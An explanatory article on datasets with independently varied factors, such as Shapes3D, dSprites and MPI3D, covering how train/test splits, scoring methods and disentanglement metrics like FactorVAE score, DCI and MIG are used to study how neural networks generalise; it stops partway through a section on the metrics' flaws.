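# Datasets with independently varied factors, such as Shapes3D, as testbeds for how neural networks generalise

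## What the datasets contain and how they are made

In a dataset with independently varied factors, a few known properties, such as an object's colour, shape, size and position, determine everything each image shows. Each property is called a *factor of variation*, or *factor* (papers also use "concept", "attribute" or "latent"). The dataset contains an image for every combination of factor values, and the full set of combinations and their images is called the *factor grid*. Researchers use factor grids to study how neural networks generalise, that is, how they behave on images unlike those they were trained on. Because the factors of every image are known, researchers can train a network on some combinations and test it on the rest.

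### The six factors of Shapes3D

Take one image from Shapes3D, a dataset that the AI company DeepMind published in 2018. A red cube stands on a green floor in front of a blue wall. Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, list the six factors behind it:

- floor colour, with 10 values
- wall colour, with 10 values
- object colour, with 10 values
- object size, with 8 values
- object shape, with 4 values
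- orientation, the angle from which the viewer sees the room, with 15 values from −30 to 30 degrees

Shapes3D contains exactly one image of each possible combination of its six factors, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images. Burgess and Kim rendered them in a simulated 3D environment from another project, Generative Query Networks. The images were used to test FactorVAE, a method for learning factors without labels.

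Because Shapes3D contains every combination of factor values, each object colour occurs with each shape in exactly 12,000 images, so the colour of a randomly drawn object gives no information about its shape. The same holds for every other pair of factors, which is what "independently varied" means.

The factors in Shapes3D are of different kinds. Tonnaer, who used the dataset in later experiments, treats shape as categorical and the other five factors as continuous, with the three colours also cyclic. These differences matter when testing a network on values it has never seen. A medium-sized cube lies between a small and a large one, but the dataset has no shape between a cube and a sphere, and the last hue on the colour circle is next to the first.

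### From factor values to an image

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, write the making of an image as

*x* = *g*(*y*)

where *y* is the list of factor values, *x* is the image and *g* is the renderer, the program that draws the scene. For Shapes3D, *y* has six entries. The image *x* has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288, because each of its 64 × 64 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. The renderer adds no randomness, so the same six values always give the same 12,288 numbers.

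Schott and colleagues also assume that *g* is injective, meaning that two different lists of factor values never give the same image. The image then contains enough information to recover every factor, and the ideal network *f* inverts the renderer, *f* = *g*⁻¹.

This assumption can fail. dSprites, an older dataset of flat white shapes on a black background, includes squares and ellipses in 40 orientations that cover a full turn. A square looks almost the same after a quarter turn, and an ellipse after a half turn, so the image often doesn't determine the angle. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) to predict all the factors. They measured its performance with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The network scored 0.823 on randomly chosen test images, and 1.000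 when they kept only orientations below 90 degrees. The errors in the first run therefore most likely came from the shapes' symmetry rather than a weakness of the network, and readers of dSprites scores need to account for this.

For tests of generalisation, the important property of the formula is that *g* stays the same between training and test, and only the choice of *y* differs. Many other robustness tests add something new at test time, such as blur, noise or artificial snow, and a network may then fail because its training images did not include it. With a factor grid, the researcher can build a test in which every factor value appeared in training and only the combinations are new.

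### Exact counterfactual images

With a complete grid, a researcher can change one factor, hold the others fixed and look up the resulting image in the dataset, without having to draw or estimate it. Such an image is a *counterfactual*, which shows how the scene would have looked if, for example, the cube had been yellow and nothing else had changed.

Finding it takes one addition. galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.shapes3d*, a program for loading the dataset, contains the arithmetic. Counting the values of each factor from 0, the position of an image in the file is

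row = 48,000 × floor + 4,800 × wall + 480 × object colour + 60 × size + 15 × shape + orientation

A scene with floor colour 2, wall colour 5, object colour 0, size 7, shape 1 and orientation 7 is in row 120,442. The same scene with the next object colour is 480 rows further on, in row 120,922, and the same scene from the next angle is in row 120,443. (At the last value of a factor the addition spills over into the next factor, so a program has to check for that.)

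Changing one factor while holding the others fixed can still affect pixels showing other parts of the scene. A larger object hides more of the wall and casts a larger shadow, so changing its size also alters pixels that belong to the wall and the floor. The renderer computes these side effects, which is much of the reason the new image shows exactly how the scene would look if only that factor had changed.

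Researchers can use pairs of images that differ in only one factor to find what causes a network's errors. If a network names an object's shape correctly when the wall is blue but incorrectly when the wall is green, and nothing else has changed, then the change in wall colour caused the error. Photographs of two different rooms would not isolate the cause, because they would differ in many other ways.

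Counterfactual images can also serve as the correct answers in training. *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (Reed, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) started from "what if" questions that people answer easily, such as how a chair would look if it were turned 30 degrees. The network received a pair of images showing a change, such as a car before and after a rotation, and had to draw a second car with the same change applied. Training compared each drawing with the true image pixel by pixel, so the true image had to be available. The car renderings made for this purpose became the dataset now known as Cars3D.

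### What a network does with an image

Most experiments on these datasets use an *encoder*, the part of a network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called the *representation*. For a Shapes3D image, the encoder might reduce 12,288 numbers to ten. A *decoder* turns a representation back into an image. Kim and Mnih (2018) trained the two together in *Disentangling by Factorising*, which introduced FactorVAE. The encoder compressed each image, the decoder redrew it from the compressed version, and training reduced the difference between the original and the copy. A network that only has to name the object's shape uses a final layer instead of a decoder, to turn the representation into one of four answers. In that task the other five factors are *nuisance factors*, which vary in the images but which the network does not have to predict.

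Any of the ten numbers may depend on several of the six factors. The first, for example, might rise with object size and also change with wall colour. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if each factor has its own number or numbers. In the ideal case, one number changes with object size but not with wall colour. Researchers built several of the classic datasets to measure how close a network comes to this ideal, which requires knowing the true factor values.

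Researchers often use a *linear probe* to find out what a representation contains. They train the encoder, freeze it, and then train a simple classifier on its output. For shape, this classifier computes one weighted sum of the encoder's ten output numbers for each of the four shapes and picks the shape with the highest sum. Because the classifier is so simple, high accuracy means the encoder already represents shape in a simple form. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Schott and colleagues instead put a small network with several layers on top of their frozen encoders. Such a network can also recover information that is encoded in a more complex form.

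Test images can be *in-distribution* or *out-of-distribution*. Suppose a researcher takes all red cubes out of Shapes3D. That removes one in forty images, or 12,000, and leaves 468,000, which still include red spheres and blue cubes. The researcher trains the network on most of these and keeps the rest for testing. The images kept back are in-distribution because they come from the same part of the grid as the training images, although the network has not seen them. The 12,000 red cubes are out-of-distribution because they come from a part that the training left out. The in-distribution score is needed to interpret the out-of-distribution score. A network that fails on both sets has not learned the task, whereas one that fails only on red cubes has learned it in a way that does not extend to the new combination.

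### The classic datasets

Five datasets recur in this research. Their makers had different purposes, and only some of them were thinking about generalisation.

| Dataset | Year | Factors (number of values) | Images | Kind of image | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallNORB | 2005 | category (5), toy within category (10), elevation (9), azimuth (18), lighting (6) | 48,600 stereo pairs | grey-scale photographs of toys | recognising objects by 3D shape |
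| Cars3D | 2015 | car model (183), azimuth (24), elevation (4) | 17,568 | colour renderings of cars | visual analogies |
| dSprites | 2017 | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 | black-and-white 2D shapes | measuring disentanglement |
| Shapes3D | 2018 | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 | colour renderings of a simple room | measuring disentanglement |
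| MPI3D | 2019 | object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two joints of a robot arm (40 each) | 1,036,800 per version | simple renderings, realistic renderings and photographs | comparing simulation with reality |

The oldest of them, smallNORB, already contains a test on unseen factor values. *The small NORB Dataset, V1.0* (Huang and LeCun, 2005) describes photographs of 50 toys taken with two cameras: ten each of animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Five toys of each category form the training set and the other five the test set, so a network has to recognise trucks it has never seen. According to New York University's description of the larger NORB collection, the toys are all of a uniform colour, so a network has to recognise them by shape. One of the five factors, the toy's number within its category, is a factor only in a loose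 sense. Toy number 4 among the trucks has nothing in common with toy number 4 among the animals, so a network could not learn this property from one category and apply it to another.

Cars3D has a similar limitation, because car identity combines everything about a car's body and appearance into one factor with 183 values. The dataset's size also differs between sources. Reed and colleagues describe 199 car models, each at 24 rotation angles. The version researchers load today, as in galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cars3d*, has 183 models at 24 angles and 4 elevations, which gives the usual total of 17,568 images.

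dSprites is the plainest of the five. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, present it as a "unit test" of disentanglement, a term that programmers use for a small check that any working program should pass. They chose the steps between neighbouring values as small as they could while keeping every image different from every other, and added no noise. Their own list has a sixth factor, colour, but white is its only value. Other researchers have since made harder variants, with coloured shapes, with a noisy background, or with patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape. In the noisy variant the factor values no longer fix every pixel, so the grid loses its exact counterfactuals.

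MPI3D took the most work, because one version consists of real photographs. Gondal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a platform enclosed by black sheets, with three lights inside and three cameras at different heights. A robot arm in the middle carried a 3D-printed object, and a table below it turned to show one of three background colours. The arm moved each of its two joints through 180 degrees in 40 steps, so each of the 72 combinations of object colour, shape and size needed 14,400 pictures. (The paper first says there are four shapes but then lists six, and only six gives 72 combinations.) Gondal and colleagues also rendered the whole grid twice by computer, once in a deliberately simple style and once so realistically that a viewer can hardly tell the images from the photographs. All three versions have the same factors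 and values, so a researcher can compare how a network behaves on a drawing and on a photograph of the same scene. A smaller fourth version, also available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, shows everyday objects in 460,800 images.

Gondal and colleagues call their dataset the first real-world 3D dataset recorded in a controlled environment. Their overview of earlier datasets does not count smallNORB as real-world, although its images are also photographs.

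### Why ordinary photographs do not give the same control

The robot-arm platform illustrates how much effort it takes to build a factor grid from photographs. A collection of photographs from the internet falls short of such a grid in several ways, and better labelling fixes only some of them.

Nobody knows the true factors behind a set of real photographs. Kim and Mnih ran FactorVAE on Shapes3D and on CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They could calculate a score for Shapes3D from the true factor values, but for CelebA they could only change one coordinate of the representation at a time and look at the decoded image, which they consider too subjective and slow for comparing methods reliably. People can add labels such as "smiling" by hand, but Kim and Mnih point out that human labels are costly and may be inconsistent or miss factors that are hard to see. Kazhdan,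 Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, add that a human annotator records a perception of the image, not the values that generated it.

Even with perfect labels, a dataset of photographs would lack most combinations of factor values, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Eighteen yes-or-no properties give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, which is more than the number of photographs in CelebA, and a face varies in far more than eighteen ways. The combinations that do occur are also unevenly spread. Two photographs of the same man with and without a beard probably also differ in his age, the light and the camera, so if a network responds differently to them, a researcher cannot tell which change caused it.

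Schott and colleagues avoided missing combinations by generating the faces with a neural network. To make their dataset, CelebGlow, they used Glow, an image generator trained on celebrity photographs, and shifted its internal representation step by step to vary each person's smile, hair colour and age. The result is a complete grid of faces, but how well its factors are separated depends on what Glow learned. If Glow learned from its training photographs that older people are less often blond, a step along "age" could also lighten or darken the hair, and there are no known renderer settings to check the images against.

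## How a factor grid is turned into a test of generalisation

A researcher turns a factor grid into a test by choosing which factors the network must predict, which combinations to leave out of training, and how to score the network's answers. A *split* is a division of the images into a training set and a test set. Papers sometimes use the same name for quite different splits, so a score for "composition" on Shapes3D is hard to interpret without knowing the split.

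### Which factors are labels

The factors a network has to predict are its *labels*, and the rest are nuisance factors. Schott and colleagues made every factor a label, so a network trained on Shapes3D outputs six numbers for each image. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) used five labels and treated orientation as a nuisance factor. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) used two labels at a time. For Shapes3D, the labels were object size and object colour, and the other four factors varied freely.

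The choice of labels determines what counts as a new combination. With size and object colour as the only labels, the 480,000 images of Shapes3D fall into 8 × 10 = 80 *cells*, one for each pair of values. Each cell holds 6,000 images that differ in floor colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. If training leaves out a cell, the network never sees that size and colour together. Camposampiero and colleagues require that, in a test of compositional generalisation, no combination of label values occurs in both the training and the test images. For a network that has to name size, shape and object colour, a small blue cube is a valid test case only if the training images contained no small blue cubes, whatever the wall colour.

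### Random, composition, interpolation and extrapolation splits

Schott and colleagues distinguish four splits:

- A *random* split draws the training images at random from the whole grid. Its test images are in-distribution, and its score serves as the baseline.
- A *composition* split leaves out certain combinations of values but keeps every single value in training.
- An *interpolation* split leaves out values that lie between others, such as medium sizes.
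- An *extrapolation* split leaves out all values beyond a threshold, such as the largest sizes.

Shapes3D has eight object sizes and ten object colours, which form 80 cells of 6,000 images each. Suppose a researcher leaves out the four largest sizes in five of the colours. This removes 20 cells, or 120,000 images. The training set still contains large objects in the other five colours and smaller objects in all ten. Only the combinations of size and colour are new, so this is a composition split. If the researcher instead leaves out the four largest sizes in every colour, this removes 240,000 images and tests extrapolation, because the training set then contains no large objects.

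| Split | Left out of training | Images left out | New to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | any 120,000 images | 120,000 | only the exact images |
| composition | sizes 5 to 8 in five of the ten colours | 120,000 | 20 pairs of size and colour |
| interpolation | sizes 3 and 6 in every colour | 120,000 | two sizes |
| extrapolation | sizes 5 to 8 in every colour | 240,000 | four sizes |

The random, composition and interpolation splits in this table remove the same number of images, so a difference between their scores cannot come from the amount of training data. However, leaving out cells can correlate factors that are independent in the full grid. In the composition split, all remaining objects in the five restricted colours are small, so colour partly predicts size.

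The splits that Schott and colleagues used act on several factors at once. For extrapolation on Shapes3D they left out the last two values of each of the three colours, the two largest sizes and the last three viewing angles. An image stays in training only if it has none of these values, which is true of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 30.7% of the images. For interpolation they left out equally many values, spaced through each range. They did not split by shape, which has no natural order. All their splits use roughly 30% of the images for training and 70% for testing. (One table in the paper has the headings for training and test the wrong way round.)

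About four in ten of the extrapolation test images on Shapes3D contain more than one unseen factor value, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an error. Schott and colleagues therefore also tested models on images with exactly one unseen value, where they could score the unfamiliar factor separately from the familiar ones.

Their composition split instead reserves certain values for training only. On Shapes3D, an image goes into the training set if its floor, wall or object has the first colour on the list for that factor, or if its viewing angle is the first one. A test image might have floor colour 5, wall colour 3, object colour 7 and angle 4. The network has already seen these three colours together from the first angle. It has also seen every other set of three of these values, so only the combination of all four is new.

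On MPI3D the same rule covers only the two joints of the robot arm. In every training image, at least one joint is in one of its first six positions, so the two are never both in later positions. Splits with the same name therefore leave out some pairs of factor values entirely on MPI3D but only sets of four on Shapes3D, which may explain some of the difference between composition scores on the two datasets.

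### Leaving out one element or a whole range

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, had already distinguished an easier test of composition from a harder one. Their networks had to compress each image and redraw it, rather than predict labels.

In *recombination-to-element*, training leaves out one combination of all the factors. On Shapes3D this was a cylinder of one size, seen from one angle, with the hues of floor, wall and object all above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the ten hues lie above 0.5, so this removes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of the 480,000 images. In *recombination-to-range*, training leaves out a combination of only some factors, whatever the values of the others. On Shapes3D training left out every image of a pill-shaped object in any of the five hues from 0.5 upwards, which removes 60,000 images.

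Montero and colleagues drew the distinction because a network can pass the element test without recombining anything. If the training set lacks an image of a purple cylinder from the front, it still has one of a purple cylinder in the same room from a few degrees to the side, and the network can rely on that nearly identical image. When a whole range is missing, such as all purple pills, no training image shows one at any size, from any angle or in any room.

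Removing a range also makes one value rarer. In the example, pills appear in 60,000 training images and every other shape in 120,000, so a network might do badly on pills simply because it saw fewer of them. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reuses this split and corrects for the imbalance by drawing the remaining images of the affected shape more often during training.

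### The similarity index and the orthotopic algorithm

Camposampiero and colleagues proposed a common scale for such tests. Let *I* be the number of labels. For each test image, find the training image that has the most label values in common with it, and let κ be the number of values they share. If all *I* values matched, the combination would not be new, so κ is at most *I* − 1. The *compositional similarity index* *c* sets the lower limit:

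*c* ≤ κ ≤ *I* − 1

When *c* is small, some test images have little in common with any training image. The value of *c* ranges from 0 (extrapolation) to *I* (ordinary in-distribution testing).

To produce a split with a chosen *c*, they use an algorithm named after the orthotope, a rectangular box in any number of dimensions:

1. For each label, choose a range of values to exclude.
2. List every possible set of *c* + 1 labels.
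3. For each set, remove from training all images in which every label of the set lies in its excluded range.
4. Use the removed images as the test set.

In other words, an image goes into the test set if at least *c* + 1 of its labels lie in their excluded ranges.

Consider Shapes3D with size, object colour and shape as labels. The excluded ranges are the four largest sizes ("large"), the five hues from cyan to pink ("cool") and the two shapes sphere and pill ("round"). Each range covers half of its factor. For *c* = 1 the algorithm goes through three pairs of labels:

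- Size and colour: it removes all large cool objects, 120,000 images. This is the composition split of the earlier example.
- Size and shape: it removes all large round objects. These are also 120,000 images, but half of them are cool and have already gone, so 60,000 more disappear.
- Colour and shape: it removes all cool round objects, of which 60,000 are left.

The test set then has 240,000 images. For *c* = 2, the only set contains all three labels, so only objects that are large, cool and round are held out. For *c* = 0, each set has a single label, so every object that is large, cool or round is held out.

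| Labels in the excluded range | Images | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60,000 | training | training | training |
| exactly one | 180,000 | test | training | training |
| exactly two | 180,000 | test | test | training |
| all three | 60,000 | test | test | test |

The index matters because a network may learn "large and cool" as one feature instead of two. At *c* = 2, such a network can still recognise a large cool sphere, because training contained large cool cubes. At *c* = 1, training contained no objects that were both large and cool, so the combined feature doesn't help. Camposampiero and colleagues call success at *c* = 1 *disentangled* compositional generalisation, and success at values from 2 to *I* − 1 *entangled* compositional generalisation.

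In the three-label example, a lower *c* also leaves less training data. To avoid this, Camposampiero and colleagues adjusted the excluded ranges to keep roughly 60% of the images for training at each *c*. With their five labels on Shapes3D, they excluded three of the ten values of each colour at *c* = 1, and eight or nine at *c* = 4. They could not keep 60% at *c* = 0, because excluding even one value of each label removes 52% of the images. Comparisons between values of *c* therefore also involve a change in the width of the excluded ranges.

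The algorithm needs only one training run to test all labels. The alternative, *pair-wise* evaluation, trains a separate network for each pair, so five labels take ten runs.

Designers of a split also choose the size and position of the excluded box. Tonnaer varied the size on two small datasets, each with two factors of 64 values. Each split removed the images in which both factors were below a fraction *r* of their range, so the removed share grows as *r*², from about 1.5% at *r* = 0.125 to 77% at *r* = 0.875. Position matters for ordered factors such as object size. If the box lies in the middle of the range, training includes values on both sides, and a network may fill the gap by interpolating. Camposampiero and colleagues always put the box in a corner.

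### A fixed number of partners for each value

Uselis and colleagues wanted to separate the variety of the training data from its amount. Their design takes two labels with *n* values each and lets every value occur with exactly *k* values of the other factor. Value *i* of one factor occurs with values *i*, *i* + 1, and so on up to *i* + *k* − 1 of the other, and the count starts again at 1 after *n*. For *n* = 4 and *k* = 2 the grid looks like this, with ● for training and ○ for test:

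| | colour 1 | colour 2 | colour 3 | colour 4 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| **size 1** | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| **size 2** | ○ | ● | ● | ○ |
| **size 3** | ○ | ○ | ● | ● |
| **size 4** | ● | ○ | ○ | ● |

In general, training covers *n* × *k* cells and the test covers the other *n* × (*n* − *k*). Every row and every column has the same number of training cells, so no value is rarer than another in training. If a factor has more than *n* values, the researchers pick *n* evenly spaced ones. With *n* = 4, they would use every second one of the eight sizes in Shapes3D, and the sizes in between would appear in neither training nor test.

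A researcher can now change *n*, *k* and the number of images per cell separately. Each cell of size and object colour in Shapes3D has 6,000 images, so the eight training cells above can supply up to 48,000. Going from 1,000 to 6,000 images per cell gives the network six times as much data but no new pairs of size and colour.

When *k* = 1, each size has a single colour of its own, so the two labels always change together and the training data does not show which label refers to size and which to colour. When *k* is 2 or more, each size occurs in more than one colour, which resolves the ambiguity.

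Training sets can be even sparser. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) describes selecting images by starting from a random one and changing one factor at a time. Ten such paths through Shapes3D gave at most 570 training images, about 0.1% of the dataset. The length of a path depends on the sum of the number of values each factor can take, which is 57 for the six factors, whereas the size of the grid depends on the product of those numbers.

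### How the answers are scored

Schott and colleagues let the network predict each factor as a number and calculated a separate R² for each factor *j*:

R²ⱼ = 1 − MSEⱼ / σⱼ²

MSEⱼ is the average squared error on the test images, and σⱼ² is the variance of the factor in the full dataset. On a random split, a model that always guesses the average scores 0. This isn't true for extrapolation, where the test values lie at one end of the range.

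Suppose training leaves out sizes 7 and 8, and the test images are familiar in every other respect. A network that always predicts the average size, 4.5, gets an R² of −0.76. A network that predicts size 6, the largest it has seen, for every test object gets 0.52, although none of its answers is right. A network can therefore get a moderate R² on an extrapolation test without extrapolating. Schott and colleagues plot negative scores as 0 and give the true values only in their tables, so their plots can also hide how bad a result is.

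Camposampiero and colleagues treated each label as a choice between classes and counted an image as correct only if all its labels were right. Under this strict measure, called *exact match*, a network that gets each of five labels right 90% of the time, with independent errors, scores only 59%. Exact match also gives no credit for near misses, so mistaking size 8 for size 7 counts the same as mistaking it for size 1.

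Uselis and colleagues averaged accuracy over their two labels. A network that always predicts the colour correctly but never the size scores 50% on this measure and 0% on exact match.

Montero and colleagues compared each redrawn image with the original pixel by pixel. The object fills only part of the picture, so a network can score well by drawing the room correctly and the object wrongly. So they also inspected the images by eye, and found that a network with a better pixel score than the others still failed to draw the left-out combination.

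### What can spoil a split

In *msd_3dshapes*, a copy of Shapes3D, TalBarami labels the ten hues from 0.0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Schott and colleagues left out 0.8 and 0.9 to test extrapolation, but hue is circular, so these two lie between 0.7 and 0.0, which were both in the training set.

Hues 0.8 and 0.9 lie between colours in the training set, so only their labels go beyond the training range. A network that blended smoothly between the two neighbouring colours would predict about 0.47 for hue 0.8 and 0.23 for hue 0.9. These errors come from interpolating between colours, although they look like a shift towards the average. Size and viewing angle are cleaner tests of extrapolation in Shapes3D because neither wraps around. Orientation in dSprites covers a full turn, so it has the same problem as hue.

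Because squares and ellipses in dSprites are symmetrical, an image from the training set can reappear in the test set with a different angle as its label. Montero and colleagues' recombination-to-element test on dSprites has this flaw. It leaves small ellipses in the bottom right corner at angles from 120 to 240 degrees out of training, but training still contains almost identical images half a turn away, at angles from 300 to 60 degrees, so a network can pass the test without recombining anything. Elsewhere, the paper describes the left-out images as large ellipses below 120 degrees, which also have near-copies in training.

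One of their range tests, which leaves out squares turned by more than 90 degrees, has the same weakness for networks that receive an image. It is still valid for a decoder that receives the factor values directly, because the decoder was not trained on those combinations of square and angle.

Schott and colleagues avoided the problem by restricting the angles. Uselis and colleagues used only the heart, which has no rotational symmetry, and Camposampiero and colleagues made orientation a nuisance factor.

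Changing one factor can also move other things in the image. In MPI3D, for example, changing the camera height changes where the tip of the robot arm appears. Schott and colleagues found that leaving one height out of training had a large effect on the overall score. Only one factor has an unseen value in such a test, but the visual evidence for the other factors changes too.

Researchers usually save several versions of a network, called *checkpoints*, during training and report the result of one. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score makes the network look better than it would in use, where nobody knows the test answers in advance. Camposampiero and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and picked checkpoints by their scores on those. In their pair-wise experiments, the chosen checkpoints were on average about nine percentage points worse on the test than the best ones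 available. Picking checkpoints by their scores on one additional left-out combination gave slightly worse test results than using the training images.

Uselis and colleagues deliberately chose checkpoints by test score, to give the networks the most favourable conditions. A failure is therefore stronger evidence than it would be with a checkpoint chosen in advance, and a high score is weaker evidence.

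### Which results are comparable

A good first step in comparing splits is to count the factors in the smallest combination of factor values that never appears in training. If the count is two, the network has to combine two values that never occurred together in training. If it is four, training has included every combination of two or three values, so the network can rely on features that merge several factors.

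| Split | Factors in the smallest unseen combination | Share used for training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues, extrapolation, Shapes3D | 1 | 31% of images | R² |
| Schott and colleagues, composition, MPI3D | 2 | 28% of images | R² |
| Schott and colleagues, composition, Shapes3D | 4 | 32% of images | R² |
| Montero and colleagues, range, Shapes3D | 2 | 87.5% of images | redrawn image |
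| Montero and colleagues, element, Shapes3D | 6 | 99.99% of images | redrawn image |
| Camposampiero and colleagues, index *c* | *c* + 1 | about 60% of images | exact match |
| Uselis and colleagues, *n* values and *k* partners | 2 | *k*/*n* of the pairs | average accuracy over two labels |

Recombination-to-range, composition on MPI3D, the orthotopic split at *c* = 1 and the design with *k* partners all leave pairs of factor values out of training, so they test much the same ability. Composition on Shapes3D belongs with the orthotopic splits at higher *c*. The index alone can be misleading. It puts the composition test images on MPI3D at the easy end of the scale because each shares all but one of its seven factor values with some training image, even though its pair of joint positions never appears in training.

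Scores from different papers cannot be compared directly, even for splits of the same kind. Camposampiero and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 11.6 percentage points lower on orthotopic splits at *c* = 1 than on pair-wise splits. The orthotopic splits leave out more of the grid and require the network to get more labels right at once. The broad ranking of network types was the same on both.

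## Learning the factors without labels

Researchers built dSprites and Shapes3D to test whether a network can learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled images. From 2016 to about 2020, most attempts used variants of the variational autoencoder.

### The variational autoencoder

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is an encoder and a decoder with random noise in between. For each coordinate *j* of the representation, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The network samples a number *z*ⱼ from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder reconstructs the image from these numbers. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the representation.

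For each image *x*, training maximises

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term, an average over the random draws, is high when the decoder's drawing matches the original. The second is a penalty. It compares *q*(*z*|*x*), the encoder's distribution for this image, with a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), the *prior*, in which every coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 if they are identical. Here each coordinate contributes

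½ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it gives the decoder only noise. To pass on the object's size, the encoder has to output different means for different sizes and keep the standard deviation small. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.3, so using the coordinate lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that.

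### The penalties of β-VAE and FactorVAE

Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2016. It multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1:

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Kim and Mnih explained the effect by splitting the penalty, averaged over all images, into two parts:

average KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) = *I*(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *q*(*z*) is the distribution of representations over the whole dataset. The second part is small when *q*(*z*) resembles the prior, whose coordinates are independent, so penalising it encourages separate coordinates for separate factors. The first part, *I*(*x*; *z*), measures how much information the representation contains about the image. A large β also reduces this information, which makes the redrawn images worse.

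FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE penalty and subtracts a new one that applies only to dependence between coordinates:

γ KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *q*(*z*₁) *q*(*z*₂) ⋯ *q*(*z*_d))

The product on the right is the distribution the representations would have if the *d* coordinates were independent but each kept its own distribution. The divergence between the two is the *total correlation*, which is 0 only when the coordinates are independent. The number γ sets the weight of the penalty.

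The penalty suits a full factor grid because the factors themselves are independent there. If one coordinate followed object size and another followed a mixture of size and wall colour, both would change with size, and the total correlation would be above 0. (If the factors were correlated in the training images, the penalty would count against a correct representation.)

Calculating the total correlation directly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so Kim and Mnih estimated it. They took a batch of representations and shuffled each coordinate separately across the batch, which destroys any dependence between coordinates. They then trained a second network to distinguish shuffled representations from unshuffled ones. The better it does this, the higher the total correlation. The estimate was consistently too low, but the true value still fell during training.

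A low total correlation does not guarantee a disentangled representation. If the encoder outputs the prior for every image, the total correlation is 0, but the representation contains no information about the image.

### How known factors make disentanglement measurable

With a factor grid, researchers can score a representation instead of judging it by eye, and three scores recur in this literature.

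Kim and Mnih's own metric, the *FactorVAE score*, requires holding one factor fixed while the others vary. A program picks a factor, such as wall colour, and draws 64 images that share one wall colour and differ in everything else. It encodes them and finds the coordinate that varies least, relative to its usual variation. If wall colour has its own coordinate, that coordinate does not vary at all. After many such batches, the program assigns each coordinate to the factor that was most often fixed when that coordinate varied least. The score is the share of new batches for which this assignment gives the right factor.

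On dSprites, the best average score was about 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. On Shapes3D, the best runs of both methods reached 1.00, but across many runs both had trouble separating shape from size.

*DCI disentanglement* measures whether each coordinate serves only one factor. (The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and most papers report only the first.) *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) gives the steps:

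1. Train a classifier made of decision trees to predict each factor from the representation, using 10,000 images.
2. Record how much the classifier for factor *j* relies on coordinate *i*. This is the importance *R*ᵢⱼ.
3. For each coordinate, turn the importances into shares *p*ᵢⱼ that sum to 1 over the *M* factors.
4. Calculate *D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log_M *p*ᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the coordinate matters for one factor only and 0 if it matters equally for all.
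5. Average the *D*ᵢ, giving more weight to coordinates with more total importance.

On Shapes3D, which has six factors, a coordinate gets a DCI score of 0.82 if 90% of its importance is for object size and 10% is for wall colour. A coordinate equally important for both still gets 0.61, so a middling score is possible even when coordinates mix factors heavily.

The *mutual information gap*, or MIG, starts from the factors instead. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced it, and the usual calculation goes as follows:

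1. Sort the values of each coordinate into 20 bins.
2. For each factor and each coordinate, calculate the mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the coordinate reduces uncertainty about the factor.
3. For each factor, subtract the second-highest value from the highest.
4. Divide by the factor's entropy, its total uncertainty, and average over the factors.

Object colour in Shapes3D has ten equally common values, so its entropy is 3.32 bits. If the most informative coordinate carries 3.0 bits of information about object colour and the next most informative carries 0.2, the gap for this factor is (3.0 − 0.2) / 3.32 = 0.84.

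### Flaws of the scores

A network might reasonably represent hue by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle on the colour circle. Together they identify all ten hues exactly, and neither depends on any other factor. The cosine alone carries 2.52 bits of information about hue and the sine 2.32, so the mutual information gap for hue is only 0.06, but DCI disentanglement gives both coordinates the maximum score.

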